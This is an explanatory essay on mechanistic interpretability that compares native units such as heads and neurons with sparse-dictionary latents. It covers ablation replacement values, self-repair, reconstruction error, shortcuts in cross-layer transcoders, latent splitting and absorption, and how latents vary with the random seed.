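Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each head. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as copies that differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query-key products, which affect the output, differed by 56%. So Adam makes a head's arbitrary internal axes influence what the head learns, but it doesn't make those axes meaningful units.

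Finer units within a head therefore need to be chosen with some care. Ahmad and colleagues work with single channels of a head's output matrix, which are arbitrary by this test. They also work with the singular directions of the combined value-output matrix, which are the output directions the head writes to most strongly. These directions stay the same whatever axes the head uses internally.

An attention head as a whole passes the test. The softmax, which converts scores into attention weights that sum to 1, acts on each head's scores separately, so mixing the queries and keys of two heads would change both heads' attention weights. The choice of axes hardly matters for a whole layer, because deleting the layer's entire output removes the same vector in any coordinates.

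None of this counts against latents, because if we rotate the residual stream, a latent's decoder direction rotates with it and still corresponds to the same content. The test rules out coordinates as units, but it is not evidence for or against any particular direction.

### Exact interventions on coarse units

Researchers can ablate heads and layers more cleanly than sparse autoencoder latents. Each head or layer adds one vector to the residual stream, and a researcher can replace exactly that vector without using an encoder to estimate it or introducing reconstruction error. However, a head or layer may serve several functions and may share a function with other units.

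The best-studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output, so no single head is the unit that copies the name. Individual heads also have more than one use. Induction heads, known for continuing repeated sequences, here signal that a name has appeared before.

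Layers are even coarser units. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether simple factual statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In Llama-3-8B, giving one neuron in layer 18 the value it had on the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right answer. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54–57%. Ablating all of layer 18's MLP would have removed the outputs of 14,336 neurons at once, without showing that one of them had such a large effect.

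Testing coarse units one at a time can also make them look unimportant when they matter. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after they removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but not after they removed all the later MLP layers together.

Dictionaries do not automatically solve the problem of several components sharing a job. Sharkey and colleagues note that it is unclear how to apply dictionaries to representations spread over several attention heads, or how to turn latents that span layers into a description of mechanisms. A dictionary on the residual stream can find a single latent for what three name mover heads write together, but the latent's value doesn't show how much each head contributed.

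### Zero, a mean or a value from another input

Even with a well-chosen native unit, a researcher who ablates it must decide what to replace its output with. Replacing it with zero can cause problems because later layers may depend on the unit's usual output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with an average instead.

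If a head's output is a constant part plus a part that varies with the input, zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains in a study of heads in reasoning models. The mean depends on the dataset used to compute it. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that one name occurs twice. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved this information. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, using a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

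Ahmad and colleagues place all these choices on one scale. For a pair of statements with opposite answers, let m be the midpoint between a neuron's two activations, and let Δ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. Replacing the activation with v then gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 reverses the signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4.

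| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Value on the partner statement, 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Dataset mean, here 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from an unrelated input, here 7 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Setting this neuron to zero pushes the signal on the true statement well past that of a typical false one and doubles the existing signal on the false statement, so it doesn't remove the signal. Setting the neuron to the dataset mean comes closer to removing it, but if the two activations had been 4.1 and 3.9, the same mean of 5 would have given doses of 10 and −10. In all three standard methods, the dose depends on the data and varies from pair to pair.

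These differences have changed published conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuit accuracies of 14–68% when everything outside the circuits was replaced with mean values. Using zeros instead reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters, because zeroing 71–95% of the connections put these models into states far from any that real inputs produce. With values resampled from other inputs, circuits in every model did slightly better on the band of inputs used to find them, which looked like specialisation. This advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation and disappeared under zero ablation.

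Mean ablation is not always reliable either. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing code documentation that the researchers had found by swapping in activations from altered prompts. Two of them, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Sensitivity to the ablation method appears to grow with the number of connections ablated, so it should affect tests of whole circuits more than tests of single neurons.

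Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage caused by replacing a unit's activation. Later layers lose the unit's information, and the replacement value can also give them misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. To minimise spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. That minimum loss measures how well the model can perform without the unit's information. But researchers have to run an optimisation on the trained model to find the constant, which raises, on a smaller scale, an objection that defenders of native units make to dictionaries.

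### When later components compensate

Choosing a better replacement value doesn't help if the rest of the model makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads, the "backup name movers", began to copy the name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three name movers reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so ablating either group alone would have understated its importance.

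In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that later layers also compensate for ablations in models other than GPT-2 small. They ablated each attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its activations with those from other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the top token's logit if nothing else changes, with the total effect of ablating it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the changes downstream. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy, but this model was trained without it.

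Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. They identified two causes. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. They estimated this at roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but cautioned that the figure is only indicative. The other cause is erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

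They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it mostly does, and that the word "repair" is misleading. They varied the dose to the neurons that carry the true-or-false signal and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer. For 68 of them the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ·λ

For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. The contribution of one such neuron in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 in the intact model to 3.9 at the most extreme dose. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead have a contribution that stays flat and then jumps. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at held-out intermediate doses with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that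 the researchers checked.

This is good evidence against an emergency switch in the units they tested, but they chose units that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and outside GPT-2 small they studied only one task. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach of their intervention followed a line, all with negative γ. Gong and colleagues' figures show the backup heads contributing 0.57 before any ablation and more with each name mover removed. This is closer to a standing response than to a switch, although they describe these heads as dormant.

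On either account, ablation shows how the model behaves without a unit, while researchers usually want to know what the unit does in the intact model, and the two can differ. The difference may also change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that compensation for one IOI name mover grew during fine-tuning on the task. A model's neurons are available at every stage of training, as Arora and colleagues say, but a neuron's ablation score could still fall between two checkpoints because other parts of the model had learned to compensate for its removal.

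Ablating units together can expose the redundancy. Gong and colleagues first remove a known group of heads, then rank the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects have grown. This ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they first removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method detects backups for a particular group rather than general fragility. The researcher must name the first group, however. Without such a guess, coarse units are more practical to test, because testing every pair takes about 10,000 combinations for the heads of GPT-2 small but about 100 billion for the neurons of Llama-3-8B.

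### How far latents share these faults

Zero is a more natural ablation value for latents than for heads and layers, because a latent is zero on most inputs. The mean may be a value the latent never takes. For example, a latent that reaches 10 on 1% of inputs and is otherwise zero has a mean of 0.1. But setting a latent to zero can still produce an unrealistic activation vector. If two latents always fire together, ablating only one of them creates a state that no input produces.

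Self-repair affects latents as much as native units, since later layers respond only to the edited residual stream. Backup heads can compensate for an edit only if they come after it. If a latent for "Mary" captured the whole signal, ablating it in the residual stream after the last backup head would remove what the name movers and backups had written together, without triggering more compensation from the backups.

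Another problem concerns what latents describe. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors even without any ablation, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution in some cases made the next layer write in the same direction instead, which resembles self-repair. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

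A dictionary trained on one layer's output can't distinguish content that lasts from content that the next layer will remove. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why many active latents seem irrelevant to the text, and why researchers have had to amplify some latents to ten times their highest natural value to steer a model. They did not test these explanations directly. The next layer can remove part of what a neuron writes just as easily. Transcoders may work better, because they model how a layer's output depends on its input and could represent the removal as part of that computation.

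## Reconstruction error in learned dictionaries

When a researcher ablates one latent and keeps the reconstruction error ε, the error cancels out of the difference between the original and ablated activations. The error matters when researchers want latents to account for a whole activation, or for all the steps behind an answer, because ε is the part no latent explains. Whether this favours native units depends on what the error contains and how much a similarly small set of neurons would leave out.

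### Variance explained and predictions preserved

The most common measure compares the error with how much the activations vary around their mean x̄:

fraction of variance unexplained = average of ‖ε‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1.

Another approach is to give the later layers the reconstruction x − ε in place of x and see how the model's predictions change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original next-token probabilities P with the new ones Q:

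KL = Σₜ P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t))

The KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction substituted in is zero only if both give every token the same probability. Many researchers instead report the rise in cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitution swaps the last two. If the first token is the correct one, the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

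A dictionary can leave little of the activation's variance unexplained and still change the model's predictions a lot. For example, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the rest of the model computes a logit as 0.1·x₁ + 3·x₂. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first coordinate captures 100 of the 101 units of variance in the activation, but only 1 of the 10 units in the logit.

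| Dictionary | Activation variance unexplained | Logit variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces x₁ exactly, omits x₂ | 1% | 90% |
| Reproduces x₂ exactly, has an error of standard deviation 5 on x₁ | 25% | 2.5% |

Training on squared error would favour the first dictionary, although the second preserves far more of what the model does.

Real models have a similar imbalance. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated how a small change in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at layer 12 affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. A few directions accounted for most of the effect. Removing the 768 least influential of the 2,304 directions improved the activations' performance on SAEBench, which tests how well representations pick out concepts. Because the ranking is an average, a low-ranked direction may still matter on particular inputs.

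### Are the errors worse than random changes?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether reconstruction errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Over about 2 million tokens of text, Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer at a time with their reconstructions, then with random vectors equally far from the originals, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. The divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random vectors. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

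Neither compounding errors across token positions nor systematically short reconstructions explained the gap. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, the ratio at the edited token stayed above 2, though the gap should have closed if errors were compounding. The gap varied widely between tokens, with many ordinary reconstructions and some very bad ones. Gurnee concluded that the errors were systematic and that reducing their size further might not make dictionaries more faithful.

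Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap between the effects of reconstructions and random changes, and traced much of it to the use of random directions as the baseline. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a random vector mostly points along directions in which they vary little. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, which should be a mixture of directions the model uses. These changes had effects much closer to those of the reconstructions. The effects were nearly the same at layer 6 but differed considerably at other layers.

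The errors are no longer mysterious, but they still do about as much damage as realistic changes of the same size, as one would expect if they contained information the model uses. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that vectors assembled from latents also do not behave like real activations. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the output until they reach a certain size, but the assembled vectors lacked this plateau.

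### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried to predict the error ε from the activation x, which should fail if ε is noise. Using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted the linear map from x that best predicted ε. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, and about half in typical cases. The error's squared length was even more predictable, at 70–95%. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

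The linearly predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that the dictionary has not learned yet. Engels and colleagues call the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, as long as the number active at a time was fixed. It fell when more latents could be active at once, and in some other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size.

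To test whether the nonlinear part consisted of features that a bigger dictionary would learn, they trained new autoencoders on each part. These left 54% of the linear error's variance unexplained and 59% of the nonlinear error's, and the latents from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. Both differences are modest. More important for circuit work, both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part, which persists as dictionaries grow, also affects the model's predictions.

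Some of the nonlinear error may come from the dictionary's own mistakes rather than from hidden content in the model, because the dictionary computes its reconstruction nonlinearly. If a latent fires when it should not, it adds fⱼ·dⱼ to the reconstruction and −fⱼ·dⱼ to the error, even though this vector was never in the model. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction predicts half of the nonlinear error, and noted that this is partly true by construction.

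A better encoder removes some mistakes of this kind. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that recalculating the coefficients for each input, while keeping the learned directions fixed, improves both the coefficients and the reconstruction on synthetic data, where the correct coefficients are known. Engels and colleagues had tried a similar procedure on real dictionaries. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

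Other errors would remain even with perfect training. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which the best possible dictionary leaves a feature in the error, such as when the feature varies widely while every latent is off. In this theory, a smaller error also does not always mean more faithful latents. If "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary with a latent for dogs must mix some of the labrador direction into that latent, however different the two directions are. This reduces the error but makes the dog latent a less accurate unit.

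### Larger and better-trained dictionaries

Scaling up the dictionary reduces the error. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With 10 million latents for an 18-layer model, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was still 21.7% with 30 million latents.

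Errors that look tolerable at each layer accumulate when the dictionary replaces every MLP. In the 18-layer model, the resulting "replacement model" matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a transcoder-based replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The two figures come from different models and prompts, so they do not show how much transcoders improved in the year between them.

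Squared error is a poor guide to how reconstructions affect a model's predictions, so one remedy is to train dictionaries on the predictions too. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, first trained autoencoders on the usual squared error, then on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with reconstructions inserted. Several other corrections brought similar gains, but combining them added little. A very small adjustment to the autoencoder achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the damage seems to have a common source that is easy to fix.

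This answers the complaint that dictionaries don't account for what later layers use well, but at least half of the gap remained. It also does not make each latent more faithful. In Karvonen's tests on SAEBench, some autoencoders became better at isolating concepts but worse at removing unwanted associations from a classifier. Relying on the output alone is also risky, because a dictionary can preserve the model's answer while changing the internal computation that produces it. Keeping squared error in the training loss limits this risk. Lee and Heimersheim found that latents from autoencoders trained on the model's output throughout had no more influence on GPT-2's predictions than ordinary latents did.

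Changing the dictionary's form can also help. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, offer a better trade-off between interpretability and added loss than sparse autoencoders. The linear path can absorb some of what the latents miss, but it is a dense matrix, so part of the computation moves into it and remains unexplained. Noroozi and colleagues trained a new kind of autoencoder on only the more influential directions of the residual stream. This slightly improved results on SAEBench when few latents could be active, but not when more could.

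### Error nodes in circuits

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that researchers can add the error back instead of discarding it, as Marks and colleagues do. Ameisen and colleagues keep it in their attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence each other and the output on one prompt, with attention patterns and normalisation factors held fixed. Each layer's error becomes an "error node", with arrows to later nodes but none coming in. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) treats the errors of single-layer transcoders in the same way.

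An error node keeps the arithmetic right, but the explanation stops wherever one appears. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for malware that the user has disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as harmful. Safety researchers may most want to understand unusual inputs like this one, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

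Two scores measure how much errors contribute to a graph. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error. If each of three successive steps receives a fifth of its input from errors, completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

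For one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The error per step was nearly the same, so the large difference in replacement probably comes mostly from path length. In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. Both scores are generous because they count a latent as explained whether or not anyone understands it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions that count only latents its procedure has sorted into groups.

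Errors can also carry a large part of a known behaviour. Marks and colleagues mapped a circuit in Gemma-2-2B that produces the right verb after phrases such as "The girl that the assistants hate". In 2025, other researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the last two. Only 0.13 of the behaviour survived, as measured by the faithfulness formula used for circuits. Errors in layers 14 to 17 mattered most.

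The researchers then kept the errors ablated and restored the values of selected latents. Restoring the most important latent in layer 18, which represents a plural subject, had no effect. Restoring 25 latents from that layer raised the score to about 0.6, and adding latents from layer 19 raised it to roughly 0.8. This suggests that errors in the middle layers carried information that later dictionaries could represent as latents. The earlier dictionaries may have missed some features. Alternatively, the model may build a feature over several layers, so that no single-layer dictionary can represent it until it is complete. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the assumptions that sparse dictionaries depend on include that each feature belongs to one layer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because restoring the later latents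 would repair the behaviour in either case.

Adding the error back makes the graph's output match the model's on the original prompt, but the same change may affect the two differently. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly worse on this test.

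### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

A dictionary can have no reconstruction error and still misrepresent the mechanism. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a layer that computes the absolute value of a number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A transcoder can learn to produce the same outputs by a different computation.

Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which Lange and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute

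(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer latents ever fired. Four of its first-layer latents each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Its circuit was a lookup table with one step, while the network needs two. Ablating the second-layer neuron in the original network destroys the answer. A set of single-layer transcoders found both steps.

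The training objective encourages such shortcuts because it penalizes each active latent, but adds relatively little penalty when an early latent that is already active writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all the latent's decoder vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate latents that each write one such vector have a total length of 4.

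Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders used similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared explanations of how the model recites "sell" at the right point in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer transcoder's graph looked like pure memorisation, while the single-layer graph also contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these latents made the model write "selling" in the real licence and shifted its predictions towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "licensing", in an invented one. This is good evidence that the model uses something the cross-layer graph left out, but it can't settle which graph is more accurate overall because nobody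 knows Gemma's full mechanism.

In GPT-2 small, latents can be compared with neurons whose role is known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11, and earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on this model. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that the transcoder's latents also favoured large numbers, but in a different pattern. One of the most influential latents could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790, while the neurons responded to the starting year much more clearly. However, Goodfire chose the latents from a single prompt and examined each one alone, so several together might still produce the right comparison.

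These results change how replacement scores should be interpreted, because a cross-layer transcoder gains much of its advantage by shortening paths. A path may be short because the transcoder has merged repeated work or because it has skipped a step that the model actually performs. Reconstruction error and error nodes cannot distinguish these cases, but ablating the model's own intermediate neurons can, as the XOR network shows.

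### The part that a few neurons leave out

The complete set of neurons in an MLP has no reconstruction error, but no researcher can understand hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. Anyone who keeps only the strongest few also leaves a remainder:

MLP(x) = Σ aᵢ·wᵢ over the neurons kept + Σ aᵢ·wᵢ over the rest

A fair comparison sets a dictionary against an equally small selection of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues did this by setting neurons with activations below a threshold to zero and varying the threshold. Both kinds of transcoder they tested did substantially better than the neurons on all their measures. But the test put neurons at an unnecessary disadvantage, because a single threshold on activations ignores the lengths of the neurons' output vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski later compared pruned neurons with transcoders on KL divergence as well as reconstruction error.

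The two remainders also differ in whether they come divided into known parts. Every term left out of the neuron sum is a known number times a known vector, and a researcher can use the model's weights to find what produced it. If a circuit of neurons explains too little, the researcher can add the omitted neurons with the largest effects until enough of the behaviour returns, though this may take so many neurons that the result is no longer an explanation. A dictionary's error has no such list of parts. To divide it up, a researcher has to train a second dictionary on it, and those that Engels and colleagues trained left more than half of the error's variance unexplained.

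## How latents change with dictionary size, random seed and training data

A dictionary with no reconstruction error would address only one part of step 3 in the argument for native units. The other objections in that step are that dictionaries split and absorb concepts and that their latents depend on how researchers train them. Many different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. The set a researcher gets depends on the number of latents, their random starting values and the text used for training. None of these choices changes the model, so differences between two dictionaries for the same layer come from how the dictionaries were trained.

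### Splitting in wider dictionaries

Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary, called its width. When Bricken and colleagues trained wider dictionaries on the same layer, single latents often split into several more specific ones.

Latents split in wider dictionaries because the training objective penalizes latents that are active on a given input, but not the total number of latents. Suppose a model writes (1, 0.3) when a text mentions a Siamese cat and (1, −0.3) when it mentions a Persian. A dictionary with one latent available for cats can give it the direction (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.09 for either breed. With two available, it can give each breed its own latent and leave no error. Only one latent is active per mention in either case, and its value rises only from 1 to 1.04. Splitting therefore lowers the error while barely increasing the sparsity penalty,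 and a wider dictionary will keep splitting a concept as long as the model writes its variants slightly differently.

This changes what an ablation removes. On a text about a Siamese, ablating the single cat latent while keeping the error leaves (0, 0.3), so later layers can still identify the breed. Ablating the Siamese latent in the wider dictionary leaves (0, 0). The wider dictionary has no latent for cats in general, and ablating both breed latents removes the breed along with the cat. Two researchers who each ablate "the cat feature" could therefore get different results from the same model, and both results would be real effects of the vectors they subtracted.

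In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether widening a dictionary eventually produces a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that have no smaller parts. Their first method, stitching, inserts latents from a large dictionary into a small one. Some of these latents could replace similar ones already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they held information the small dictionary had missed.

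Leask and colleagues' second method tests whether latents have parts. They trained another sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", to break down the decoder directions of the first. Latents of a large dictionary often turned out to be combinations of latents from a smaller one. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Widening a dictionary therefore adds features that a smaller one misses, but also adds more latents that are combinations of others. They advise researchers either to look for canonical units by other means or to choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

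Developers also choose how many neurons a model has, but that number is fixed once they have trained the model, so researchers studying Llama-3-8B don't have to choose how many neurons its layers have.

### Absorption and the word "short"

In absorption, a general latent survives alongside the specific ones but has gaps. Suppose a model writes (1, 0) for any word that begins with S, and adds (0, 1) for the word "short" in particular. The activation is then (1, 0) on "sun" and (1, 1) on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words exactly:

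| Word | Activation | Separate latents: "starts with S", "short" | Absorbing latents: "starts with S", "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the latent for "short" has a decoder direction along the diagonal, so it adds the initial S as well as the rest of the word. The latent for S must then stay off, or the reconstruction would include the S twice. An ordinary encoder can do this by using the direction (1, −1) for the S latent, which gives it a value of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

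The penalty on latent values is 2 for "short" in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second. The absorbing dictionary therefore scores better on the training objective, and training for longer or with a better optimiser would not remove the gap.

Suppose a researcher asks the model for the first letter of "short" and ablates the S latent to see whether the model uses it. The latent's value is zero, so the edit subtracts nothing and the answer doesn't change. In this example, a later neuron reads the first coordinate, just as it does for "sun", and its input is still 1. The researcher might wrongly conclude from the unchanged answer that the model recognises "short" as a whole word and answers from memory. Ablating the latent for "short" does break the answer, but it also removes everything else the model represents about the word, so this test cannot isolate the letter either.

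If a neuron is at zero on "short", ablating it would also change nothing. That null result is informative because the neuron contributed nothing to the forward pass, whereas a latent at zero shows only that the encoder assigned nothing to it.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measures splitting and absorption using first letters, since anyone can check which words begin with S. It uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. To detect splitting, the researchers train classifiers on only the k most useful latents and measure how accuracy improves as k grows. Accuracy hardly changes for the letter N, but for L it rises sharply between one latent and two, so the dictionary has divided L between them. The researchers identify these splits before measuring absorption so that they don't count a word as absorbed when a second L latent covers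 it. Splitting was more frequent in sparser dictionaries, and absorption in wider or sparser ones.

The obvious remedy, a narrower dictionary with more latents active at a time, would miss more features, as the stitching experiments show, and would need more latents to explain each activation. A researcher can also look for the letter in the activation with a probe, a classifier trained on labelled words. This would catch the gap on "short", but only because the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

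### Different random seeds

A dictionary's directions start at random values generated from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

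The order of latents within a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair latents between dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

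This definition of "shared" is fairly loose for ablation. Under Li's formula for comparing two edits, a pair with a cosine of exactly 0.7 would differ by 0.6 of the squared size of the edit, even if the two latents fired on the same inputs in the same amounts. The limit in Li's test was 0.25. Many shared pairs are far above the similarity threshold, but some would not be interchangeable in an experiment.

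Dictionaries trained from different starting values can differ because the loss has many local minima, and training can settle in different ones. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when dictionaries were wider or had more latents active at once, and more overlap when they trained for longer. Absorption is probably not the main cause, since allowing more latents to be active should reduce absorption, yet it also reduced the overlap. Earlier work had found that more than 90% of latents recurred across dictionaries for GPT-2, but these dictionaries were smaller and used the older penalty on latent values. TopK autoencoders were less repeatable than those trained with that penalty, even at the same sparsity.

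Paulo and Belrose tested whether latents that don't recur are simply failures of training. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict which texts would activate the latent. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some of the others also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, against an average of 0.72 for the dictionary. Its closest partner in the other run, which scored 0.56, responded to characters embedded in longer words, so the second dictionary apparently had no equivalent latent.

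Latents that differ between runs could still be faithful units. If a model has far more features than a dictionary has latents, each run may find a different selection of the features the model uses. But with enough runs, nearly every latent found in one should then also appear in another. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are too few to extrapolate with confidence, but they give no sign that the runs are exhausting a common set of features.

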